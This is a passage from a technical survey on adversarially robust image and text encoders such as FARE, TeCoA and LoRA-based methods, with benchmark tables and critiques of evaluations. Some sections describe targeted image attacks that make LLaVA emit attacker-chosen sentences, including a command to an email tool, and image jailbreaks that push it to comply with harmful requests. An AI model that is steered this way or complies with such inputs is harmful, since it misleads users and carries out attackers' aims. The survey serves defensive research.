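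Sharing an encoder also lets an attack made for one model work on another. Images altered by up to 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder reduced LLaVA's captioning score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, to 25.5. The score is CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. With the 2/255 FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same images. This test is easier than the one in the table because the attacker did not compute the perturbations against FARE.

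### Targeted attacks, hallucinations and jailbreaks

A targeted attack succeeds when the model outputs the exact sentence the attacker chose. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six such sentences on LLaVA, including false claims about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and a command to an email tool, with 25 images for each. With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded on all 150 images at both 2/255 and 4/255. With the robust encoders, it never succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded on 3.3% of images with the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255, 2.0% with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and none with either encoder trained at 4/255.

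These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. With only 500 steps, their success rate against the original CLIP at 2/255 fell from 100% to 59.3%, so a shorter test would have made an undefended model look partly robust.

The POPE benchmark tests for hallucination by asking whether a given object is in an unaltered image. LLaVA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.5 with the original encoder. It fell to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA at the 2/255 training budget, and to 76.3 and 72.2 respectively at 4/255. Scores on illustrated science questions followed the same order with smaller gaps, at 64.5% with the original encoder, 62.3% with FARE at 4/255 and 59.9% with TeCoA at 4/255.

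For the jailbreak test, the attacker optimized an image to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. The table gives the number of 40 requests that succeeded:

| Image encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The robust encoders removed most of the effect of the altered image up to 32/255, but LLaVA still obeyed the dozen or so requests that it obeyed without the alteration. The resistance at 32/255, eight times the training budget, is suspiciously good. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since better jailbreak attacks could exist.

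### Zero-shot classification, where TeCoA still wins some comparisons

The classification tests used the first two attacks of AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, at 2/255 and at 4/255:

| Image encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 |
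| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven more points of clean accuracy, but its advantage under attack is much less certain. Its half-point lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which both encoders score 50% even without an attack. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

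TeCoA is also more robust than FARE when the attack exceeds the training budget. For the encoders trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, its accuracy is 6.5 points higher. For the smaller ViT-B/32 trained at 1/255, TeCoA and FARE were nearly equal under attack at 1/255 (38.2% and 38.0%), but at 4/255 TeCoA's accuracy was 9.6% and FARE's was 2.9%. This may be because TeCoA's loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, so training widens the margin. FARE reproduces the original model's margins, which are narrow.

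Training an encoder to preserve its embeddings on ImageNet photographs doesn't preserve them on every kind of image. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, FARE at 4/255 reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly below TeCoA's 22.5%. FARE doesn't need a list of class names, as TeCoA does, but its results still depend on its training images. FARE can train on any collection of images, and Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

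In a test on ViT-B/32 at 4/255, a tenfold higher learning rate raised FARE's ImageNet accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 14.8% to 20.2% but lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. FARE uses the lower rate. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences barely changed the results.

### Choosing between supervised and label-free training

| | TeCoA | FARE |
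|---|---|---|
| Training target | The text embedding of the correct class | The original embedding of the clean image |
| Requirements | Labelled images and a matching text encoder | Unlabelled images and a frozen copy of the encoder |
| What it preserves | The match between images and the training classes' names | The direction and length of embeddings, at least for images like those in training |
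| Main strengths | Accuracy on the training classes; resistance to attacks beyond the training budget | Clean accuracy on other datasets; performance inside existing vision-language models |
| Best use | A classifier with a known list of classes and labelled data | A replacement encoder for systems that already depend on CLIP |

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained three smaller CLIP encoders with both FARE and TeCoA at 4/255. Averaged over 13 datasets outside ImageNet, FARE had 4 to 7 points more clean accuracy on every encoder, while TeCoA had 2 to 3.4 points more robust accuracy at 4/255. At 2/255, their robust accuracy was within about a point. So for zero-shot classification, FARE mostly offers a better tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, not more robustness.

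The choice between FARE and TeCoA matters more for tasks far from ImageNet's classes. Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the category of its nearest neighbour in a small labelled collection. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional encoder, the FARE version caught 92.2% of unaltered pornographic images, about the same as the original CLIP, and the TeCoA version caught 79.0%. Attackers who knew the encoder but not the labelled collection then altered the images by up to 8/255 to make them pass as safe. The detection rate fell to 4.2% for the original CLIP, 75.0% for FARE and 70.4% for TeCoA. With a ViT-B/16 encoder and no attack, FARE caught 94.8% of the images and TeCoA only 32.2%.

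### Sim-CLIP: the same idea without a frozen target

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the frozen original with the encoder in training itself. A "siamese" arrangement passes the clean image x and the attacked image x′ through the same weights, and training brings the two embeddings into line:

$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}}=-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(\phi(x'),\mathrm{sg}(\phi(x))\big)+\cos\big(\phi(x),\mathrm{sg}(\phi(x'))\big)\Big]$$

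The stop-gradient, sg, treats an embedding as a constant during the weight update. Hossain and Imteaj include it to prevent collapse, in which the encoder minimizes the loss by giving every image the same embedding.

As written, the formula can't do that. The first term sends a gradient through the attacked embedding and the second through the clean one, and the two gradients add up to exactly half the gradient of the plain loss −cos(φ(x′), φ(x)) with no stop-gradient. SimSiam, a self-supervised method with a similar loss, breaks this symmetry with a small extra network on one side, but the Sim-CLIP loss has none. The encoder probably avoids collapsing because it starts from CLIP and trains for only two epochs at a low learning rate.

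The Sim-CLIP paper's criticism of FARE is also weaker than it looks. The paper argues that squared distance works badly in high dimensions and favors pixel-level similarity over meaning. But FARE compares embeddings, not pixels, and for vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so a cosine loss is a squared distance too. Sim-CLIP differs from FARE in leaving the embedding's length free and having nothing that ties the embedding to the original encoder's.

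Despite this, Sim-CLIP outscored FARE in most of their tests. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's COCO captioning score on clean images was 122.3 with Sim-CLIP and 119.4 with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 90.3 and 83.5. In a targeted attack at 4/255 on encoders trained at 2/255, the model produced the attacker's chosen sentence in 1 of 100 cases with Sim-CLIP and 3 of 100 with FARE.

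The captioning test in the Sim-CLIP paper probably used a weak attack. Hossain and Imteaj report COCO scores of 67.9 at 2/255 and 56.1 at 4/255 for OpenFlamingo with the 4/255 FARE encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues report 30.9 and 22.8 for the same combination, but they got 67.9 and 55.6, almost exactly the Sim-CLIP figures, when they tried an older, single-stage attack for comparison. The ranking might change under the stronger attack, so it isn't clear that Sim-CLIP is more robust than FARE.

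### DINO and judgements of similarity

Unlike TeCoA, FARE can train an image encoder that has no text encoder, and Croce and colleagues applied it to DINO and DINOv2, which were trained on images alone. They tested whether the fine-tuned encoders agree with human judgement on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people looked at a reference image and chose which of two others resembled it more. An encoder agrees with them if the image they chose is the one whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity with the reference. In the attacked test, a 100-step version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD perturbs the reference image by up to 4/255.

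| Encoder | Clean, original | Clean, after FARE | Attacked, original | Attacked, after FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 1.1% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 71.8% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 74.3% |

The fine-tuning raised clean accuracy for every encoder, although adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers it. DINO's gain was small on NIGHTS and larger on BAPPS, a second dataset with distorted image patches, where its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.4%. The gains also appear on the part of NIGHTS whose images don't come from ImageNet, so familiar ImageNet classes don't explain them.

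Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that a tiny perturbation can change, and that people don't use those features to judge similarity. This would explain why TeCoA also helps. With ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA did better than FARE, scoring 92.3% on clean images and 81.9% under attack. The robust figures look sound because running the attack on the FARE ConvNeXt-B for 1,000 steps instead of 100 left its score under attack at 74.3%, and the gradient-free Square Attack produced no further failures.

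For finding photographs of the same landmark, the order reverses again, and FARE does better than TeCoA. On the medium-difficulty part of a Paris dataset, the mean average precision was 74.6 for the original ConvNeXt-B, 64.1 with FARE and 58.8 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, it was 2.4, 58.6 and 57.4. Preserving the original embedding therefore helps when that embedding already works well for the task, but not when it works poorly.

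### Robust text encoders

FARE leaves CLIP's text encoder open to attack. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, moved its loss to text. Let S be a sentence, S′ an altered version and d(S, S′) the number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The text encoder ψ then learns to minimize

$$\max_{d(S,S')\le k}\big\|\psi(S')-\psi_{\text{org}}(S)\big\|_2^2$$

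PGD doesn't work directly on characters, so the LEAF method uses a two-stage search. It tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position where the loss rises most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Both stages can process a whole batch at once. For 128 sentences, the attack took 3.2 seconds, against 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an existing attack called Charmer. After one epoch of training ViT-B/32, accuracy under attack was 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with Charmer.

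A single character can change what a sentence means, for example by turning "bear" into "beer". Training the encoder to ignore that change would teach it to treat different meanings as the same. LEAF therefore rejects alterations that create new English words. Without this rule, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With it, accuracy fell only to 72.6%, but robustness to text attacks was about three points lower than without the rule.

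Fine-tuning used 80,000 captions for 30 epochs with k = 1. For ViT-L/14, Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined the result with a FARE image encoder trained at 2/255. AG-News is a set of news items in four topics, which CLIP classifies by comparing each text with a picture for each topic:

| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one character changed |
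|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The image attack is again the first two parts of AutoAttack, and the text attack is Charmer. The two encoders work together even though they were trained separately, because each stays close to its original embeddings. The text encoder can also replace the one in an image generator such as Stable Diffusion without retraining, and the pictures then match misspelled prompts better. When an attacker changed two characters in a search query, the robust pair ranked the correct COCO photograph first for 40.2% of queries, compared with 30.7% for the original CLIP.

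FARE also scaled to larger image encoders. On ViT-H/14, with half the usual number of training steps, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.8%, while robust accuracy at 2/255 rose from zero to 48.4%. ViT-g/14 lost four points of clean accuracy and reached only 41.8% robust accuracy, perhaps because it was trained with smaller batches.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test LEAF against attacks that alter the image and the text together, or against attacks that replace whole words. It is therefore still unknown whether LEAF protects against the word-swapping attack that had nearly defeated TeCoA's text encoder.

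### Adding captions back

In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combined FARE's loss with supervision from full captions. They argued that matching clean embeddings does too little against attacks on the link between image and text. Their loss adds a caption term to half of FARE's squared distance:

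$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t^+))+0.2\big)+0.5\,\big\|\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $t^+$ is the image's own caption and $t^-$ is the most similar caption among the other images in the batch. The first term is zero once $t^+$ scores at least 0.2 higher than $t^-$. The attack maximizes the same combined loss.

ImageNet has no established captions, so Wang and colleagues trained on COCO, and retrained TeCoA and FARE there too. All three used ViT-L/14 and ten-step PGD at 4/255. Each cell gives the average clean score, then the score under attack at 4/255:

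| Method, trained on COCO | Zero-shot accuracy, 11 datasets | LLaVA captioning (CIDEr) | LLaVA question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.4 / 16.5 | 64.7 / 20.9 | 43.0 / 21.3 |
| FARE | 58.3 / 21.6 | 82.7 / 30.6 | 48.1 / 23.6 |
| Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning | 57.4 / 23.0 | 80.8 / 32.7 | 47.5 / 24.5 |

The captions raise accuracy under attack by one or two points and lower clean accuracy by one or two. Most of the robustness comes from FARE's term. At 2/255, FARE's term alone gave 37.7% zero-shot accuracy, the caption term alone 33.7%, and both together 38.9%.

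In another of their tests, choosing the *least* similar caption as $t^-$ reduced zero-shot accuracy at 2/255 to 0.2%. This is hard to explain, because that choice should make the caption term almost always zero and leave mainly FARE's term, which had reached 37.7% on its own.

The training images seem to matter more than the extra term. On the same 11 datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues' ImageNet-trained FARE encoder averages 62.6% on clean images and 31.0% at 4/255, well above either COCO-trained method. The two papers use similar attacks, though their test images and length of training may differ. TeCoA gains even more from training on ImageNet, averaging 54.6% on clean images and 30.6% at 4/255. COCO has only 80 object categories against ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its labels give a supervised method fewer distinctions to learn from.

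## Adapters, LoRA and prompts built for a non-robust start

TeCoA and FARE usually adjust every weight of the image encoder, so each hardened version has to be stored as a separate full-size model. Adapters, LoRA and prompts need only a small addition to a shared model. But in Hua and colleagues' comparison, these methods did much worse from a standard starting model than from a robust one, and some runs never learned the task. From 2022 onwards, several groups designed versions specifically to add robustness to a standard model.

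LoRA is the basis of many of them. With its low-rank correction BA added to a frozen weight matrix W, a layer turns an input x into

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. ViT-B, the transformer in many of these experiments, has 12 layers, each with a query matrix and a value matrix that are both 768 by 768. At rank 16, the correction to one matrix has 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 weights. Correcting both matrices in all 12 layers takes 589,824 weights, or about 0.7% of the model's 86 million.

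### Prompts made of pixels

An even smaller intervention changes only the network's input. In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) trained patterns eight pixels wide to add to every image before classification. The network was a standard ResNet-18 with 94.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A single pattern for all images gave only 27.75% clean accuracy and 16.9% under PGD-10 at 8/255. One fixed pattern can't counter every perturbation, because an attack computes a different one for each image.

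Giving each of the ten classes its own pattern made results worse at first, with 19.69% clean and 13.91% robust accuracy. The class of a test image is unknown, so the classifier has to try all ten patterns. It measures the network's confidence in "cat" with the cat pattern, in "dog" with the dog pattern and so on, and chooses the class with the highest confidence. But a pattern trained only on cats pushes *any* image towards "cat", so the network can confidently classify a dog carrying the cat pattern as a cat.

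The final method, C-AVP, trains the patterns together. Let $f_j(x+\delta_i)$ be the network's confidence in class j when image x carries the pattern for class i. For an image of class y and every other class i, extra loss terms encourage three conditions:

- $f_y(x+\delta_y) > f_i(x+\delta_i)$, so that the classifier selects the right pattern;
- $f_y(x+\delta_i) > f_i(x+\delta_i)$, so that a wrong pattern doesn't change the answer;
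- $f_y(x+\delta_y) > f_y(x+\delta_i)$, so that the right pattern helps more than a wrong one.

This raised clean accuracy to 57.57% and robust accuracy to 34.75%. The second condition mattered most, since adding it alone raised robust accuracy from 13.91% to 25.40%.

Even so, C-AVP lowers clean accuracy by 37 points, and its robust accuracy stays well below the roughly 50% that full adversarial fine-tuning reaches on CIFAR-10 at this budget. It also needs one pass through the network per class, which is manageable for ten classes but not for 1,000. Chen and colleagues describe their test examples as attacks on the pretrained model. An attack on the whole system, including the choice among the ten patterns, might succeed more often.

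### FullLoRA

*FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of a normally trained ViT-B with those of an adversarially trained one to find out why ordinary LoRA falls short. The differences were especially large in layer normalization, which comes before each attention and feed-forward block. This normalization shifts and rescales a vector of features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies each feature by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Ordinary LoRA leaves those scales and offsets frozen at their non-robust values.

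Their remedy gives the LoRA correction a normalization of its own:

$$h = Wx + BA\Big(\alpha\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta\Big)$$

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the input's features, α and β are the new learned scale and offset, and ⊙ is feature-by-feature multiplication. FullLoRA also adds these modules to the layer that turns image patches into vectors and to the classification head, where LoRA is not normally used.

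The new normalization changes less than this explanation suggests. Multiplying the columns of A by the entries of α gives another matrix of the same size, which training could have found without α. The offset β only adds a constant to the output. The only other change is that the input is normalized, which may make training more stable. Unlike an ordinary LoRA update, the correction can't be merged into W after training, but it adds little time at inference.

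Yuan and colleagues started from ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B models and trained them for 40 epochs with PGD-10. At rank 32, ordinary LoRA trains 4.72 million weights and FullLoRA about 4.85 million. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.83% / 48.26% | 84.11% / 45.13% | 87.16% / 46.97% |
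| CIFAR-100 | 61.02% / 27.49% | 63.91% / 22.53% | 61.23% / 25.80% |
| TinyImageNet | 44.79% / 22.07% | 45.12% / 18.42% | 45.25% / 20.80% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 93.40% / 67.60% | 94.00% / 60.00% | 93.48% / 64.02% |
| ImageNet | 73.82% / 47.39% | 73.84% / 42.32% | 73.98% / 45.17% |

FullLoRA recovers between half and two thirds of the robust accuracy that ordinary LoRA loses. On CIFAR-10, most of that comes from putting LoRA in more places, which raised robust accuracy from 45.13% to 46.26%. Adding the normalization brought it to 46.94%. Doubling the rank to 64 gained only another 0.2 points. (The ImageNet row looks high for 8/255. In Croce and Hein's tests, an older robust ImageNet model kept only 27.6% at half that budget.)

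Ordinary LoRA did not collapse in any of these experiments, but in Hua and colleagues' tests it stayed near chance on Caltech256 when starting from a standard pretrained model. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 500 training images per class, while Caltech256 had 57. Yuan and colleagues also gave LoRA a learning rate of 5, fifty times the rate for full fine-tuning. The earlier failures may therefore be due more to settings and data than to LoRA.

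### AdvLoRA and HyperAT

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposed AdvLoRA, which changes how LoRA's two thin matrices are initialized. AdvLoRA groups the columns of a pretrained matrix W into r clusters. The cluster centres form one thin matrix, and each column's distances to the centres form the other. A short optimization then brings their product close to W, and a learned number α controls how strongly the product affects the layer.

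The aim is to start with related weights grouped together, but the correction no longer starts at zero. If the product matched $W$ exactly, the layer would start by computing $(1+\alpha)Wx$ instead of $Wx$, so the initial value of $\alpha$ matters a lot.

Ji and colleagues tested BLIP on retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the reverse. The PGD attack changes only the pictures or, for videos, 20% of the frames. In their method section, they describe the attack budget only as often smaller than 8/255. When they adapted BLIP in conventional ways, including full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA, attacks lowered average performance by about 31% across the MSCOCO photographs and the MSR-VTT videos. When they added adversarial training, ordinary LoRA and linear probing still gave little robustness, and full fine-tuning needed far more trainable weights. They report that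 AdvLoRA avoids both problems. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a related method that uses LoRA when only a few labelled examples are available.

*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combines several kinds of adversarial training in one model. Its method, HyperAT, uses a hypernetwork, a small network that outputs the weights of another network.

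1. For each batch of images, pick one of four training methods at random. The four are plain adversarial training, TRADES and two later variants called MART and DKL.
2. Give the hypernetwork vectors that identify the training method, the layer and the position within the layer. It returns the LoRA matrices A and B for that place.
3. Attack the images and compute the loss as the chosen method prescribes, then update the hypernetwork. The vision transformer stays almost entirely frozen.
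4. After training, average the four sets of LoRA weights into one.

A variant called HyperAT+ replaces the plain average with learned proportions. These are the results for ViT-B, again as clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Dataset | Plain adversarial training, all weights | DKL, all weights | HyperAT | HyperAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.22% / 48.55% | 85.11% / 49.21% | 85.54% / 50.29% | 85.96% / 50.47% |
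| CIFAR-100 | 65.43% / 25.90% | 62.21% / 26.22% | 66.04% / 27.22% | 65.33% / 27.58% |
| Imagenette | 87.89% / 60.42% | 87.50% / 62.50% | 88.23% / 65.10% | 90.62% / 65.89% |

HyperAT is thus the rare parameter-efficient method that beats full fine-tuning when starting from a model without robust pretraining, but its gains are modest. Lv and colleagues report an overall improvement of 7–8% over plain adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 that matches the sum of the gains under three attacks. Under AutoAttack alone, the gain is 1.7 points. When HyperAT combined only two training methods, robust accuracy was 48.21%, slightly below plain full fine-tuning, so the result depends on which methods are combined. HyperAT also trains 18.26 million weights, about a fifth as many as full fine-tuning and several times as many as ordinary LoRA.

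Their paper also casts doubt on FullLoRA's advantage. In their own CIFAR-10 runs at rank 16, ordinary LoRA scored 47.25% under AutoAttack and FullLoRA scored 47.14%. The two groups evidently implemented FullLoRA differently, since Lv and colleagues count 9.40 million trainable weights at this rank and Yuan and colleagues count 2.46 million.

### Robustness Tokens

A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens, one for each patch. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) appended ten learned tokens to that sequence and left all the model's weights unchanged. Their main model was DINOv2. For its base size, the ten tokens contain 7,680 numbers in total.

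With f for the encoder, r for the new tokens, x for the clean image and x′ for the attacked one, training maximizes

$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x']),\,f(x)\big)$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged. The second pulls the features of attacked images back to their clean values, which is also FARE's aim. Training took about 200 steps with a batch size of eight, so 1,600 ImageNet images were enough.

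Pulfer and colleagues then trained ordinary linear classifiers for ImageNet on the features and attacked them with 30-step PGD at 8/255:

| DINOv2 size | Clean, original | Clean, with tokens | Attacked, original | Attacked, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Base | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Large | 85.5% | 84.2% | 0.3% | 62.9% |
| Giant | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.3% | 63.1% |

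The attacker in these experiments does not know the tokens. In both training and testing, the attack runs against the original DINOv2, on the assumption that the defender keeps the tokens secret. The same results against an attacker who knew the tokens would be astonishing for 7,680 numbers and a few minutes of training. Pulfer and colleagues call their setting white-box because the attacker knows all the original weights, but white-box usually means that the attacker would have the tokens too. The AutoAttack results, 46.4% for the base model and 60.1% for the large one, have the same limitation.

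The PGD attack is also weaker than its budget suggests. Pulfer and colleagues require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels between the original and attacked images. That limits the root-mean-square change to 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5/255, whereas a typical PGD attack at 8/255 changes many pixels by nearly the full 8/255.

The table does show that an attack computed on the public model often fails against the modified one. That has some value, because many deployed systems use public backbones. But such tokens are so quick to train that an attacker could train their own set and use them to compute the attack. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

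### Prompt tuning for CLIP

A prompt for CLIP can also go in the text. Instead of writing "a photo of a" before each class name, one can learn the vectors that the text encoder receives there. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses this to defend against altered images, in a three-step method called AdvPT.

1. Attack each training image once with PGD-10 at 8/255, pushing its embedding away from the clean one.
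2. Store the attacked embeddings. The image encoder has no further part in training.
3. Learn 32 vectors to place before the class names, so that the text embedding of each class moves closer to the stored embeddings of its images.

AdvPT runs the attack once per image rather than once per image in every epoch, which avoids nearly all the computation of adversarial training. But the image encoder stays as fragile as before. CLIP's text embeddings act as a classification head, and AdvPT retrains that head on a frozen, non-robust encoder, an approach that had already failed in the linear probing experiments. An attacker can compute a new perturbation against the retrained text embeddings.

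Zhang, Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights of both encoders but not the learned prompts, so AdvPT, like Robustness Tokens, depends on secrecy. In the tests of *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024), text-only prompts scored near zero under AutoAttack on many datasets.

Text prompts are much more useful on an encoder that is already robust. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tuned only the text prompt for image encoders already hardened with TeCoA. Compared with hand-written prompts, adding a single learned word raised clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 8.5 points on average. Their method, APT, needs a robust backbone because most of the robustness comes from TeCoA rather than the prompt. Running TeCoA on ordinary CLIP is enough to produce such a backbone.

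*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces FAP, a method designed for ordinary CLIP. FAP learns prompt tokens for both encoders, along with projections that link the image prompts to the text prompts, and freezes the rest. Prompts inside the image encoder can change how it processes an attacked image, which a text prompt can't do. FAP also learns the text prompts from attacked images, because a hand-written description contains no information about the perturbation. Its objective protects clean accuracy too, since a prompt trained on only a few examples per class can otherwise lose much of what CLIP learned in pretraining.

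*TAPT* (2024) tested prompts tuned on 16 ImageNet images per class, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and a PGD-100 attack at 1/255. Average accuracy under attack over ImageNet and ten other datasets was 20.8% with prompts in the image encoder alone and 22.7% with separate prompts in both encoders. With image prompts alone, accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 3.9% to 61.2%. TAPT's own method adjusts the prompts again for each test image, which moves some of the computation from training to inference.

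Later work has mostly refined the prompts. *MoAPT* (2025) trains several adversarial prompts instead of one, and *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) proposes "disentangled" prompt tuning. Prompts inside the image encoder give a standard pretrained model some protection at 1/255, but it is limited. There is no comparable evidence for them at 8/255, where Hua and colleagues' prompt-tuned standard models did poorly on Caltech256.

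### A robust auto-encoder in front of the model

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, put the whole defence, an auto-encoder, in front of the pretrained model. The auto-encoder compresses and reconstructs each image, and the model receives only the reconstruction. If an attack barely changes the compressed version, it should barely change the reconstruction either.

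The auto-encoder, with encoder e and decoder g, learns to minimize

$$\|g(e(x))-x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\max_{x'}\ell_{\text{con}}\big(e(x'),e(x)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a contrastive loss $\ell_{\text{con}}$, weighted by λ, which is low when the compressed attacked image lies closer to its clean version than to other images. Training uses one-step attacks and never runs the pretrained model. Afterwards, a linear classifier learns the new task from the features of reconstructed images.

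The pretrained model, a large vision transformer called ViT-MAE, stayed frozen for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the auto-encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.56% to 79.31%. At 8/255, it raised accuracy from 2.83% to 47.99% under PGD-10 and from 1.19% to 40.31% under PGD-20. These attacks compute gradients through the entire system, including the auto-encoder, unlike the attacks used to test Robustness Tokens and AdvPT.

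The robust accuracy figures are still doubtful. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy by nearly eight points, so the attack had probably not converged. The reported accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.05%, but it should be lower than the PGD-20 score because AutoAttack is the stronger test. Either AutoAttack did not run properly or the auto-encoder disturbs the gradients. It is safest to treat 40.31% as an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

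The pattern reverses on CIFAR-100, for which Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the pretrained model on clean images. With the adversarially trained auto-encoder, robust accuracy was 56.59% under PGD-20 but 18.25% under AutoAttack. An auto-encoder trained without the adversarial term scored 18.48% under AutoAttack, so the adversarial training seems to have added nothing on this dataset.

Liu and colleagues compared the auto-encoder with adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model, using only the aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10 to keep the computation for full fine-tuning manageable. Full fine-tuning reached 95.39% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. The auto-encoder reached 80.28% with a classifier trained on clean images and 87.03% with an adversarially trained one. The auto-encoder's training data also matter, since one trained on CIFAR-100 reached only 21.29% under PGD-10 when used for CIFAR-10.

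### Language models

With language models, the attack takes most of the computation in adversarial training. Words are discrete, so finding a text that defeats a model's safety training means searching through many candidate strings, and repeating that search at every training step is very slow. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead attacked the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Gradient steps work on embeddings as they do on pixels, so the attack needs orders of magnitude less computation. They used LoRA to train the model to refuse harmful requests even when the embeddings had been perturbed, and added a second loss on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, this also improved resistance to attacks made of real text,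 which was not guaranteed because most perturbed embeddings correspond to no actual words. The starting models had received ordinary training, but some had already been taught to refuse harmful requests, so the task was partly to protect existing behaviour.

### How much time these methods save

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured how much time training fewer weights saves. They fine-tuned a Swin-B transformer on Caltech256 for 40 epochs on one A100 GPU, with no attack, the usual seven-step PGD, or a one-step attack similar to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

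The amount of computation in each training step explains their results. If a forward pass through the network is one unit of work, carrying the gradient back to the pixels takes about one more unit, and computing gradients for all the weights takes about another. An attack step needs a forward pass and the gradient at the pixels, so seven steps take 14 units. The weight update that follows takes 3 units in full fine-tuning but only 1 in linear probing, because the gradient stops at the head.

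| Method | No attack | Seven-step attack | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
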